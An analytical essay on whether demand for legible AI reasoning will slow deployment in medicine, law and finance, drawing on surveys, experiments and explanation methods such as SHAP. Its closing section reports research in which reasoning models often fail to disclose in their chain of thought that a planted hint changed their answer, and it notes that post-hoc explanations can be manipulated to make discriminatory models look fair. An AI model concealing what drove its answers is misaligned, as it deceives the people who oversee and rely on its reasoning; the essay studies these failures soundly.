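# Will demand for legible AI reasoning slow deployment in medicine, law and finance?

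## The question, its terms and the argument

Doctors, lawyers, bankers and the authorities that supervise them often say that they must be able to follow an AI system's reasoning before they rely on it. This is hard with modern AI because a large neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and image readers, computes its output using billions of numbers set by a training process rather than by a person. If hospitals, banks and courts insist on reasons they can follow, AI may reach them later than its abilities alone would suggest. Whether it does, and how much later, depends a good deal on what "reasons" and "reach" mean.

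In the mid-1990s, researchers needed a tool to estimate how likely a pneumonia patient was to die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and the rest treated at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that they chose logistic regression, a simple formula that adds up weighted risk factors, over a more accurate neural network. A doctor could read how the formula arrived at each estimate, while the neural network gave no reasons. On one set of records, the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. The score is the chance that a model rates a random patient who died as higher-risk than a random patient who survived, so guessing gets 0.5.

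The reason was that another system in the project, which produced readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The pattern was real. Hospitals sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A tool that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have sent home people in serious danger. The researchers assumed that the neural network contained the same error, and they knew several ways to repair it, but they couldn't find out what other errors the network contained. Logistic regression had the asthma error too, but they could fix it there by changing one weight.

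Caruana and colleagues later reanalyzed data from 14,199 of the patients using a newer kind of readable model, which draws one curve per risk factor and lets a doctor inspect and edit each curve. It scored about 0.86, slightly better than the less readable methods they ran beside it. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a 2017 talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Caruana reported that chest pain and heart disease had also looked protective, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. The researchers' caution was therefore justified, but sacrificing accuracy turned out to be unnecessary, at least for data of this sort.

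### What counts as legible reasoning

An AI system's reasoning is legible if the person who must rely on its output, or answer for it, can follow an account of how the system reached that output. Legibility therefore depends on the reader. A risk formula, for example, may be clear to a statistician but useless to the patient. *Explainability as a Compliance Requirement* (Shah, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) adopts a formal definition that also depends on the audience: an aspect of a system is explainable to an addressee in a given context if someone or something supplies information that lets the addressee understand that aspect.

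An account can also be easy to follow but false. A faithful explanation describes what actually produced the output. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) ask that an explanation make sense to its audience and, separately, that it correctly reflect the system's process. Whether the decision itself was right is a further question. It is also easy to produce a faithful explanation that is too illegible for anyone to use. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, point out that one could simply print every number in a neural network.

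Most explanations of opaque systems are post-hoc, meaning that a second method constructs them after the fact. They may fit the decisions that people have checked but be wrong about others. Sheh and Monteath warn that users may be unable to tell such a rationalisation from an accurate account of how the system reached its decision.

Language models add a difficulty of their own because their chain of thought, the intermediate text they write before an answer, looks like reasoning. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted models many times from each step of their solutions to mathematics problems and measured how much that step changed the chance of ending at the same answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote at two different points that it might have made an error, and a reader could not have told from the text which remark mattered. The first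 left the chance unchanged, while the second raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

AI researchers mostly use "interpretability" to mean the study of a model's internals. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei gives an example from Anthropic, the AI company he runs. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, researchers can trace how internal activity representing "Dallas" triggers activity for "Texas", and then for "Austin". Such work may one day produce faithful explanations, but someone would still need to put them in terms a cardiologist can follow. Disclosure is much weaker than explanation, since a letter telling a patient that AI read her scan gives no reasons.

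Validation means evidence from tests, trials or monitoring that a system performs well, whether or not anyone can follow its reasoning. It is the obvious alternative to legible reasoning as a ground for trust, but the two are not independent, because reading a model can reveal errors that tests miss. In the pneumonia records, asthmatics did die less often, so a test on held-back records would have counted the model's error as correct. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describe a more recent failure. A tool from the hospital-software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they already suspect sepsis. Someone who could read the model might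 have noticed this problem quickly.

### What "deployment" can mean

Deployment can reach four stages. A tool is available if a doctor or lawyer could open it today. The second stage is use by individuals, and the third is when an institution makes the tool part of its ordinary procedure. In the fourth, the tool takes delegated decisions, which take effect without a person deciding each case. Anything short of that last stage is advisory use, in which AI drafts, summarises or recommends, and a named person decides.

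Researchers make similar distinctions. In *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) distinguish between an organisation's choice to buy a tool, a professional's choice to consult it, and how often the professional defers to its advice. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) distinguishes firms that use AI in at least one function from firms that have embedded it in recurring processes. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) describes a typical path from trying out a chat, to getting help inside existing software, to delegation. The gap between people using AI and work depending on it can be very large. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of US adults had used generative AI, while the technology accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Both figures are old by now.

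A demand for reasons could halt one stage of deployment without affecting another. A company can put a chatbot online without asking any hospital, so availability seldom depends on anyone understanding how the model reasons, except where a regulator must clear the product first. A lawyer who asks for a draft can check it against the sources and may not care how the model produced it. Yu and colleagues interviewed 16 people across medicine, law, journalism and the public sector, and seven complained that AI's decisions were more opaque than human ones. Three interviewees, only one of them among those seven, spoke more favorably of chatbots because users can question them.

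Institutions are harder to satisfy. Shah and colleagues interviewed ten engineers who had used AI to turn written requirements into designs for products such as aircraft, cars and medical devices. One called explainability "the biggest barrier to adoption". Another's team kept AI outputs away from outside parties because it could not explain them. Yet seven of the ten were still using the tools and checking the results by hand, which took up much of the time saved. Ten engineers can't represent bankers or surgeons, but in this group the lack of explanations added work more often than it prevented use.

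Delegating a decision to AI differs from taking its advice because no person is left to give their own reasons. A loan officer who takes AI's advice can still write down why she refused an applicant. If the system refuses the applicant by itself, the lender must meet any legal duty to give reasons with whatever the system can produce. Most doctors or bankers could therefore use AI every day without delegating any decisions to it.

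### How technologies spread

New technologies rarely spread at a steady pace. The share of possible users who have adopted one usually follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears an upper limit. Hall and Khan, in *Adoption of New Technology* (2003), treat this pattern as the sum of many individual decisions in which possible users weigh uncertain benefits against uncertain costs. In one model they review, people learn about the technology from neighbours who already use it, so adoption is slow while users are few, speeds up as their number grows, and slows again when hardly anyone is left to adopt it.

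The economist Zvi Griliches fitted such curves to the spread of hybrid corn across American regions in 1957. According to the summary in Stokey (2018), *Technology Diffusion*, he described each curve by its starting date (when a tenth of the acreage had switched), its slope and its ceiling. "Slow deployment" could mean a change in any of the three. A hospital regulator that insists on readable models may postpone the start. Doctors who each need convincing flatten the slope. A rule that no machine may refuse a loan without giving true reasons might lower the ceiling, in which case some uses never arrive and "delay" is a little misleading. The adoption lag, the time between a technology becoming available and its use by a stated share of possible users, captures the first two effects but is undefined for a share above the ceiling.

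Research on diffusion suggests that trust, complementary investment and institutional fit shape how a technology spreads. Trust is the most obvious of these. Brookings' *Putting on the brakes*, a commentary that predates the current generation of AI, observes that business leaders must believe a technology will be reliable, and that public unease can hold it back even when it makes economic sense.

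Complementary investment is the spending on data, training, workflow and reorganisation that a technology needs before it becomes profitable. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that adoption among large US companies has more than quadrupled from 5% in 2022. It also finds that profitability follows a "J-curve" at firms that integrated AI deeply, falling before it rises. Institutional fit is the match between a technology and the structures, norms and laws around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect all of these to change slowly, over decades.

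Legible reasoning affects trust in AI and, where law or professional habit calls for reasons, how well AI fits into existing work. It does not help a hospital integrate records held in four incompatible systems.

### The argument

People have put the case for delay quite bluntly. Amodei writes that opacity keeps AI out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical uses, and that for mortgage assessments it is "literally a legal blocker". The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* argues that interpretability research could widen adoption, and cites a 2021 warning from the National Security Commission on AI that systems which people perceive as unreliable or unpredictable will "stall out". (That warning is about reliability, which is not the same complaint as opacity, and good test results might answer it.) Spelled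 out, the argument needs four premises:

1. People able to block deployment demand legible reasoning.
2. The most capable AI cannot supply it at acceptable cost.
3. Those people will accept nothing else in its place.
4. This demand, and not some other obstacle, is the binding constraint.

Therefore the demand will slow deployment.

All four premises have to hold for the same field and the same kind of deployment. The argument might be sound for automatic loan refusals but fail for the drafting of clinical notes. "Legible reasoning" also has to keep one meaning throughout. If hospitals and courts want only a readable account, premise 2 looks weak, because language models already write those routinely. If they want a faithful account, premise 2 becomes much stronger, but premise 1 then needs evidence that they insist on faithfulness and would reject a fluent but unfaithful account.

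Premise 1 is about people who can veto deployment: the hospital committee, the bank's risk officers, the supervisor, the judge and the professional who signs. A survey in which doctors say they would like explanations barely tests it, because the doctors don't have to give up anything to get them. Evidence that people choose the more accurate tool when explanations mean lower accuracy would count against the premise. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) gave 36 members of the British public that choice. For stroke diagnosis, 31 chose the most accurate system, which explained almost nothing. This is evidence against the claim that patients insist on reasons, but it is weaker evidence against the premise, because patients don't decide which systems hospitals buy.

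The cost in premise 2 may be lost accuracy, money or hours of checking. Readable models that match the best opaque ones would count against the premise. The pneumonia sequel is one such case, though it used a table of 46 patient features, not free text or images. The law firm Debevoise's *AI Explainability Explained* (2025) raises a different objection, arguing that people cannot fully account for their own decisions either and that, for most decisions, generative AI can already match the level of explanation we expect of people. A finding that reasoning gets harder to follow as models improve would support the premise. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) found a weak tendency in that direction among 12 open models (a correlation of −0.39 between a model's accuracy and how much its reasoning helped weaker models). The readers in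 that study were other models, so it provides little direct evidence about doctors.

Premise 3 fails wherever institutions accept validation, a human signature or a right of appeal in place of an explanation of the AI's reasoning. The philosophers Bjerring and Busch argue that once AI is more accurate than doctors, doctors have a prima facie professional obligation to align their verdicts with it, even though they cannot understand how it works. A profession that took this obligation seriously would have a reason to stop demanding legible reasoning. Evidence for the premise would be cases where buyers or regulators rejected well-tested tools solely because nobody could follow how the tools reached their results.

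Premise 4, which concerns the binding constraint, is probably the easiest to overlook. A binding constraint is the obstacle whose removal would bring deployment forward; removing any other obstacle changes nothing. The premise is doubtful if tools with good explanations spread no faster than equally good tools without them, or if institutions mostly complain of something else. Yu and colleagues looked at ten papers on why organisations do or don't adopt AI. All ten mentioned problems with data, five mentioned a lack of data governance and regulation, and four mentioned the wish to save money or time. Opacity is not among the recurring factors Yu and colleagues single out. In support of the premise, Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of prediction to make decisions about individuals and found mostly old, simple, readable statistics and no modern methods. They attribute this to safety,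 because a model that people cannot understand is hard to test for every condition it will meet.

The size of any delay also depends on the other obstacles. Suppose a bank needs three years to put its customer data in order and two years to get explanations that satisfy its supervisor, and it works on both at once. The explanations then add no delay. If they take five years instead, they delay deployment by two years.

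## How strong the demand is: surveys and choice experiments

The argument for delay assumes that people who can block deployment demand legible reasoning. Finance is a good place to test this assumption because a bank's supervisors and customers can both ask why it made a decision. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2025) reports interviews, held between April and November 2025, with 20 people who had worked with AI in finance. Twelve were at banks, five at AI vendors, and the rest at consultancies and an electronic-money firm. Each ranked five considerations for deploying AI (accuracy, compliance, ease of understanding, cost and speed) and then explained the order. The researchers based their conclusions on these explanations and ran no statistics on the rankings, because the sample was small and hand-picked.

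Most interviewees treated accuracy and compliance as prerequisites. Ease of understanding came next. Evite and colleagues call it a gateway to adoption because it decided whether staff would trust and use a system that was already accurate and compliant. A developer at one bank said nobody would use his model if he could not explain what it was doing. Cost and speed usually ranked lower, although a project manager warned that staff would ignore a tool that took an hour to answer.

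This seems to rank explanation below accuracy and compliance, but the categories overlap. An interviewee who certifies AI systems said that a financial firm would not get approval without explainability. Another said that explanations were mostly for the regulator. Two managers at the same bank said that European supervisors do not allow neural networks in decision-making, though the actual rules may be less strict. A banker who ranks compliance first may therefore be asking for explanations to satisfy a supervisor.

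A case under a more permissive supervisor supports this reading. The developer's team, working in Asia, built an opaque credit model that used unusual data such as app log-ins and cash-machine visits. The bank adopted it, and its credit-card base grew by 40%. An AI vendor's executive said that regulators in the region were not yet asking how such models work. The bank's own business staff, however, wanted to understand the model. The developer showed them charts from SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides a prediction among its inputs. They could not follow the charts because they were used to the weights in a simple formula, so he rewrote the results by hand in terms they knew, and the project went ahead.

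Yu and colleagues interviewed 16 American decision-makers, who described a wider set of concerns. Six came from medicine, two from law, and four each from journalism and the public sector. Some were researchers who had worked closely with practitioners. Yu and colleagues sorted their answers into four factors: the person's own background, their view of the tool (including its opacity and errors), the consequences for them if it fails, and the effects on others.

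One legal interviewee gave probably the best reason for caring about opacity. Probation officers used to tell courts whether a defendant was likely to reoffend, and a defence lawyer could cross-examine them. Now the lawyer may get a score from a program and has nobody to question. In medicine, however, an explanation would not remove several of the interviewees' worries. They asked who would be liable for a mistake, and one said that a doctor who is liable does not want instructions from a tool that is not. Others complained that tools fitted badly into their daily work.

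Yu and colleagues also compared the four fields' use of AI to search and analyse documents. Journalists, lawyers and public-sector staff had adopted it, while the doctors said such tools were rare in practice, even though reading patient histories is a large part of their work. The tools are presumably about equally opaque in every field, so opacity alone can't explain the difference. Ease of checking explains some of the difference. For example, a public-health worker who asks AI for a spreadsheet formula can type it in and see whether it works. The doctors also had established risk scores to use instead and doubted AI would add much.

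### Patients and the public

The views of patients and defendants matter to the premise mainly because professionals and politicians appeal to them. The citizens' juries that van der Veer and colleagues studied are useful evidence because the jurors had time to think. In February 2019, two juries of 18 people, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, spent five days hearing expert witnesses and discussing four uses of AI. For each use, they chose among three systems: one that gave a full explanation but was less accurate than a human expert, one that gave a partial explanation and was as accurate as an expert, and one that gave almost no explanation but was more accurate than an expert.

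| Use of AI | Full explanation, lowest accuracy | Partial explanation, expert accuracy | Almost no explanation, highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplants | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Before the juries met, 23 of the 36 jurors said they were not very comfortable, or not at all comfortable, with fully automating more decisions as systems improved. Yet nearly all the jurors chose the unexplained system for kidney transplants. One compared a match to a lottery win, where the winner doesn't need to know the order in which the balls came up. In criminal justice, 28 of the 36 gave up accuracy to get at least a partial explanation.

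The jurors' reasons may explain why. They valued explanations that help people learn something and improve their prospects, or that help someone detect bias. A rejected job applicant or a defendant who wants to challenge a decision can use that information, while a stroke patient mostly needs the right treatment quickly. This suggests that demand for reasons will be stronger in law and lending than in diagnosis, though the juries did not consider lending.

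The researchers picked the accuracy levels to make the choice clear, and real systems may gain much less accuracy by giving up explanations. The juries also met before chatbots became common. The two juries disagreed about recruitment. In Coventry, 14 of the 18 jurors chose the middle option, while the Manchester jurors split evenly among the three.

People resist AI more when the alternative is a human doctor than when it is another AI system. In *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, an American experiment from 2023, 52.9% of respondents chose the human doctor and 47.1% an AI clinic. The researchers varied what the respondents' own doctor told them. One of the largest effects came when the doctor said that studies in leading journals had proved the AI more accurate than specialists. This raised the odds of choosing the AI by a factor of 1.48, which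 would turn an even chance into about 60%. Two other changes would each turn an even chance into about 56%. In one, the doctor already recommended the clinic to every patient, and in the other, clinic staff spent 45 minutes learning about the patient's life and preferences.

Validation therefore persuades some patients to choose the AI, but many still choose the human, even when told that the human is less accurate.

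Some of this remaining resistance may arise because patients overestimate how well they understand a doctor's or pharmacist's reasoning, which they may understand only slightly better than the AI's. *The effect of subjective understanding on patients' trust in AI*, a 2024 study of hospital services that prepare intravenous drugs, found that patients felt they understood AI less well than humans. The researchers suggest this as a reason patients trusted the AI service less. They relate it to the "illusion of explanatory depth", the tendency to overestimate how well one understands how things work, which psychologists have mostly recorded for mechanical devices and natural phenomena.

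The study measured how well patients felt they understood, and people can feel they understand something they can't explain. But if the illusion of understanding doctors is a large part of the problem, patients are comparing AI with a doctor who seems familiar rather than one whose reasoning they can follow. A short, plain description might then satisfy them whether or not it accurately described the AI's reasoning, and so might years of ordinary use. Neither would satisfy a lawyer who wants to challenge how a risk score was calculated.

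### Two vendor surveys of 2026

Two 2026 surveys of people who work in finance seem to contradict each other. The market-research firm IDC ran one, and the accounting-software company Sage announced its results in a press release, *Finance Leaders Demand AI Transparency as 71% Reject Unexplained Decisions* (2026). *The Emerging Economics of Agentic AI in the Finance Function* (Permenter and Bindels, 2026), a brief by two IDC analysts, gives a fuller account. The other survey comes from the research firm FT Longitude with Microsoft and SAS, which makes data-analysis software. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports its main figures.

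| | Sage and IDC | FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 2,275 senior finance staff in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Africa | 300 banking leaders in 31 countries |
| Where they work | Firms with 20 to 1,999 employees, in many industries | Banks |
| On unexplained AI | 71% would veto a 99% accurate system that lacked a "reasoning trace" | 63% would use a black-box model if it performed better than an explainable one |
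| On autonomous AI | About 38% expect to pilot AI agents for transactions within two years | 76% expect autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031 |

The headline figures, 71% and 76%, are compatible because the first measures what people would refuse and the second measures what they expect to happen. A banker could expect AI to be approving loans by itself in 2031 and also expect it to give reasons for each loan it rejects.

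The 71% and the 63% are harder to reconcile, since both concern a system that performs well without explaining itself, but the respondents do different jobs. A finance manager at a medium-sized company worries about invoices, reconciliations and monthly accounts. If a 99% accurate tool handles 10,000 invoices, it gets 100 wrong, and without a record of what it did, the manager has no easy way to find them. A bank that makes thousands of loans expects some to fail, and it can profit from a model that picks better on average even if nobody can say why a particular loan went bad.

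The surveys also differed in what respondents had to give up for an explanation. The IDC question gave a high accuracy figure but no alternative to compare it with, so respondents could refuse the tool without losing anything. The bankers were told that the opaque model would bring better performance, returns or liquidity than the alternative. Like the jurors in the medical cases, people seem less attached to explanations when they must give up a stated gain to get one.

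"Reasoning trace" can also mean something fairly modest. According to Permenter and Bindels, finance leaders in follow-up interviews wanted to see which source each figure came from, what the tool had assumed and which items it had flagged as unusual, rather than explainability in the abstract. Ordinary software can record much of this even if the model's internal workings remain unreadable, so a good audit trail could give most of the 71% what they want.

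Organisations may not pay much extra for AI that shows how it produces its outputs. Sage's press release says that 54% would pay more for it. The brief adds that about one in six would pay 20% to 49% more, and around 4% would pay more than that. Permenter and Bindels acknowledge that this does not show a broad willingness to pay large premiums.

Both sets of figures should be treated with some caution because the sponsors benefit from concern about opacity. Sage markets its AI as explainable and traceable. SAS sells banks software for keeping track of their AI models and checking them for bias and drift, so it benefits from a finding that bankers are tempted by black boxes, just as Sage benefits from a finding that finance managers reject them. Sage's documents also give different shares of respondents in North America, 63% in the press release and 46% by the brief's own counts. This discrepancy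 probably matters little for the 71%, which the brief describes as consistent across regions, but it is a reason to trust the smaller figures less.

### An experiment with real loans

People can say in a survey that they want explanations without having to read any. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, tested whether people would look at an explanation when one was available. Chan recruited people online to act as loan officers for a private American lender. They decided how the lender would allocate real $10,000 loans between two unemployed borrowers, one rated low-risk by an AI and the other high-risk. If a random draw picked a participant's response, that response determined what the borrowers received.

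*Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, Chan's (2025) preregistered plan, set a target of 2,500 participants in two equal groups. One group got a fixed bonus of $0.50. The other got $1.00 only if the loan was repaid, so they had the same incentive as the lender. These amounts come from Altiorem's summary of the paper, *Preference for explainable AI*. Many participants could choose whether to see the AI's risk rating, an explanation of it, or both. Explanations came in three versions. The least informative was a vague description of how a neural network predicts risk. Another added a SHAP breakdown of the financial factors behind the high-risk rating, and the fullest also included race and gender.

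The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants chose to see a loan's risk rating, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. Participants whose bonus depended on the loan being repaid were more eager to see the rating but, by Altiorem's account, 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation.

Chan attributes this to wilful ignorance. An explanation might reveal that the AI had marked a borrower down for being a woman or not white, and it is more comfortable to follow a profitable recommendation without knowing that. To test this, he replaced race and gender with an odd or even phone number for some participants. The difference between the two pay groups then almost disappeared. It also shrank when participants expected the explanation to be purely financial. Participants who saw an explanation revealing that race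 and gender had raised a borrower's risk rating were 7.4 points more likely to move towards an equal allocation.

In this experiment, participants lost little or no accuracy by skipping the explanation, because the AI's recommendation already maximised profit. Any harm fell on the borrower whom the AI had marked down. Chan designed a second experiment to test whether people recognise when an explanation would improve their predictions.

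In this experiment, participants predicted whether a past borrower had repaid a loan. The AI had labelled the borrower high-risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment, and participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then found out, for free, that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because participants who learned that the gap had caused the label could now tell that the AI had misread a harmless fact. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. When a short tutorial explained this logic, it rose by 23.7%. Chan reports that explanations improved accuracy in this setting, so people who undervalued them gave up better predictions without noticing.

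People can want explanations for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Value of AI Explanations* (Chan, 2025), the registered plan for the second experiment, lists curiosity and a sense of control as well as usefulness. A doctor who says in a survey that she wants explanations might have any of these reasons, but curiosity alone seems unlikely to make her reject a tool that works.

The participants were recruited online and paid a dollar or less. Unlike real loan officers, they had no supervisor to satisfy and no legal duty to write to the applicant they refused. The experiment therefore measures how much people want explanations for themselves when nobody requires them to have one. Fewer than half took an explanation that was available on request.

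### From stated demand to refusal

Doctors in experiments sometimes reject correct advice from AI, but it isn't clear that they do so because the AI gives no reasons. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a 2025 study, examiners looked for signs of disease in Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. AI helped them overall, especially the less experienced ones, but they disregarded its correct indications in nearly 16% of cases. Experienced examiners were the most reluctant to trust the AI, and they remained more confident than the others whether or not it was right. The researchers think these examiners may have preferred their own expertise. They suggest that explanations or confidence scores might help, but the study did not establish this.

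Most physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a set of experiments from 2026, relied too much on an AI system that had wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a treatment. The physicians could see from the recoveries that the treatment worked equally well for everyone or, in another version, that it did not work at all. Most still treated the supposedly sensitive patients more often and judged the treatment more effective for them. Their behavior showed no strong need to understand a classification before relying on it. An explanation might not have helped, since Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports research suggesting that explanations can make bad recommendations more persuasive.

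Neither study offers much evidence on whether a hospital would buy the tool. The finance surveys allow a rough comparison, for institutions, between what people say they would veto and what they already use. The IDC brief estimates that finance leaders spend about 13 hours a week checking the outputs of AI and other automated systems, though some respondents may have counted their whole team's time. It also estimates that reconstructing how AI arrived at its outputs takes up about 26% of the time that AI saves. If that is right, these firms already use poorly explained AI and still keep about three quarters of the time it saves, which gives them a good reason to continue using it.

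This suggests that an institution faced with a poor explanation will often pay someone to check the work before it gives up the tool. The 71% may still have meant what they said. A manager who can reconstruct an output by tracing its sources might still veto a tool that made this impossible.

The effect on delegated decisions is probably larger. Of the IDC respondents, 58.9% said complete visibility into an AI's reasoning would increase the speed or volume of autonomous transactions, but only about 24% said it would extend autonomy to higher-stakes decisions. At least in company finance departments, better explanations would then mostly lead to more automation of routine work that people can already review.

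Banks seem to be using AI before their controls for it are ready. Gibson reports that all but one of the 300 in the FT Longitude survey use some form of AI in credit and risk decisions, and 82% use generative AI for decision-making. Only 18% have fully working governance processes for it, and 92% have at least one language model that was developed or operates outside their formal governance. A bank's official policy on explanations may therefore be stricter than its practice. These figures don't show how much of this AI only advises a person, and an unapproved chatbot that summarises documents is very different from one that refuses loans.

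There is also a bias in the other direction. Interviewers can ask people who use AI how they put up with its opacity, but they can learn much less about a project that a risk committee rejected. Evite and colleagues warn that their interviews may under-represent abandoned projects for this reason. None of these researchers followed a set of tools through an institution's approval process and recorded why any that failed were rejected, which would be the most direct test of the premise.

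The best predictor of refusal may be whether someone else will ask for the reasons. Chan let participants in the loan experiment reduce the pay of others who had a stake in repayment and had accepted a biased recommendation. On average they took away 13.3% of earnings, according to Altiorem, and the penalty was 51% higher for people who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender affected the rating. Participants often avoided explanations when making their own decisions but punished others for doing the same. Supervisors, judges and hospital committees are in the position of the participants who set the penalties. Surveys of doctors and loan officers may therefore overstate how much users of AI will insist on reasons, and provide little evidence about the people who review their decisions.

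## Whether AI can give reasons that are readable, true and useful

Demands for reasons can delay AI only if they are hard to meet. Premise 2 is that the most capable AI cannot supply legible reasoning at acceptable cost. Developers have four main ways to supply it. They can build a model simple enough to read, explain an opaque model with a second method, show the text a language model writes before its answer, or link the answer to sources the reader can open. Only the first guarantees a true account of what produced the output.

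### Models simple enough to read

A readable model needs no separate explanation, because people can follow its calculation themselves. If a scorecard adds 20 points for a steady job and subtracts 15 for a missed payment, a loan officer can repeat the computer's exact calculation by hand. Explaining each additional decision takes almost no extra work. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the Vector Institute in Toronto, therefore advises developers to choose readable models over post-hoc explanations whenever the readable models perform well enough.

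The case for readable models is strongest where mistakes can do serious harm, because people can find the mistakes before they harm anyone. Finding them takes some knowledge of the subject, and only someone who knew how hospitals treat asthmatics could see the danger in the asthma error. A readable model can also grow too large to read, since a doctor could inspect 46 curves in an afternoon but not 46,000.

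The main dispute is over how much accuracy is lost by making a model readable. Ramachandram and colleagues cite research suggesting that readability and accuracy need not conflict over the whole process of building a model. One plausible reason is that people who can read a model notice and fix faults in the data. The follow-up pneumonia study, in which the readable model was as accurate as the opaque ones, also supports this view.

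The usual reply is that how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model depends on the task. In the pneumonia records, people had already reduced each patient to meaningful values such as age and blood pressure. A scan or a contract reaches the model as pixels or words. A single pixel means little, so the model has to combine a great many of them, and no model small enough for a person to read can draft a contract.

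Insisting on a readable model can do harm when it is much less accurate than the alternative. Ramachandram and colleagues imagine a diagnostic tool that is wrong 2% of the time but gives no reasons, and a physician who is wrong 15% of the time but can explain every decision. They expect most people to hesitate over the tool, even though choosing the physician would mean 130 more wrong diagnoses among 1,000 patients. Most of the British jurors who faced a similar choice for strokes did not hesitate.

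Premise 2 is therefore weak for predictions from tables, such as credit scores and risk scores, where an institution can often use a readable model and lose little. It is much more plausible for language and images, where the institution must use one of the other three methods.

### Explaining an opaque model afterwards

The most common kind of post-hoc explanation is feature attribution, and a leading example is SHAP, the method behind the charts that confused one bank's staff. Suppose a lender's model puts the average applicant's risk of default at 10% and one applicant's at 40%. The model's three inputs are her low income, her high debt and a gap in her employment. SHAP divides the extra 30 percentage points among these inputs.

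It starts by asking what the model would predict, on average, if it knew only some of them. With invented numbers, the answers might be:

| Facts known | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Income | 16% |
| Debt | 22% |
| Gap | 10% |
| Income and debt | 28% |
| Income and gap | 28% |
| Debt and gap | 22% |
| All three | 40% |

SHAP then calculates how much each fact changes the prediction as the facts are added one at a time. Three facts can be added in six orders, and a fact's contribution is the average change it makes across all six.

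Debt adds 12 points wherever it comes in the order, so its contribution is 12. The gap adds 12 points if the income is already known and nothing otherwise. Income comes before the gap in three of the six orders, so the gap's average contribution is (12 + 12 + 12 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 6 = 6. Income adds 6 points when it comes before the gap and 18 when it comes after, which averages 12. The three contributions sum to 30, as they must. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) gives the general formula for any number of facts.

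The arithmetic is correct, but the result can still mislead the applicant. It attributes 6 points to the gap, but from her income and debt alone, the model would have predicted 28%, 12 points lower. The list of contributions also doesn't show that the gap mattered only in combination with her income. She could check the sum but couldn't use it to work out what would have got her the loan.

Attribution also takes time. Each new feature doubles the number of combinations, so the 46 features in the pneumonia records have about 70 trillion. Programs therefore take shortcuts. FastSHAP, which Popoola and Sheppard describe, trains a second neural network to estimate the contributions, so one opaque model is used to explain another. In stroke care, where minutes matter, Ramachandram and colleagues note that a full explanation of a scan can take too long, so hospitals often settle for a quicker and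 narrower one.

More seriously, a dishonest developer can manipulate these explanations. Popoola and Sheppard review demonstrations in which researchers manipulated SHAP and a similar method, LIME, to produce fair-looking explanations for discriminatory models. They conclude that post-hoc methods, however well engineered, cannot certify that a model reasons fairly. This matters to a lender that must give refused applicants its true reasons, and to the supervisor who checks those reasons.

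Attribution can be extended to language models. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) describes a method that changes a prompt in many small ways, measures how far each change shifts the output, and fits a simple formula to estimate each word's influence, which is displayed as a heat map of the prompt. The paper's timing tests used 60 variations, so one explanation can require dozens of runs of the model. A heat map might show a lawyer that the word "indemnity" affected a draft clause, but it would not show why.

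### Reading the chain of thought

A chain of thought is far easier to read than a heat map, and language models write one anyway, but it is harder to establish whether it is faithful. Researchers usually test this by planting a hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. Each model answered each question first without a hint, then with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favoured option C. If the model switched to the hinted answer, Young attributed the switch to the hint. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint.

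The first well-known results were discouraging. Chen and colleagues (2025), as reported by Young, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In a similar test, Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found a rate of 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young's own figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%.

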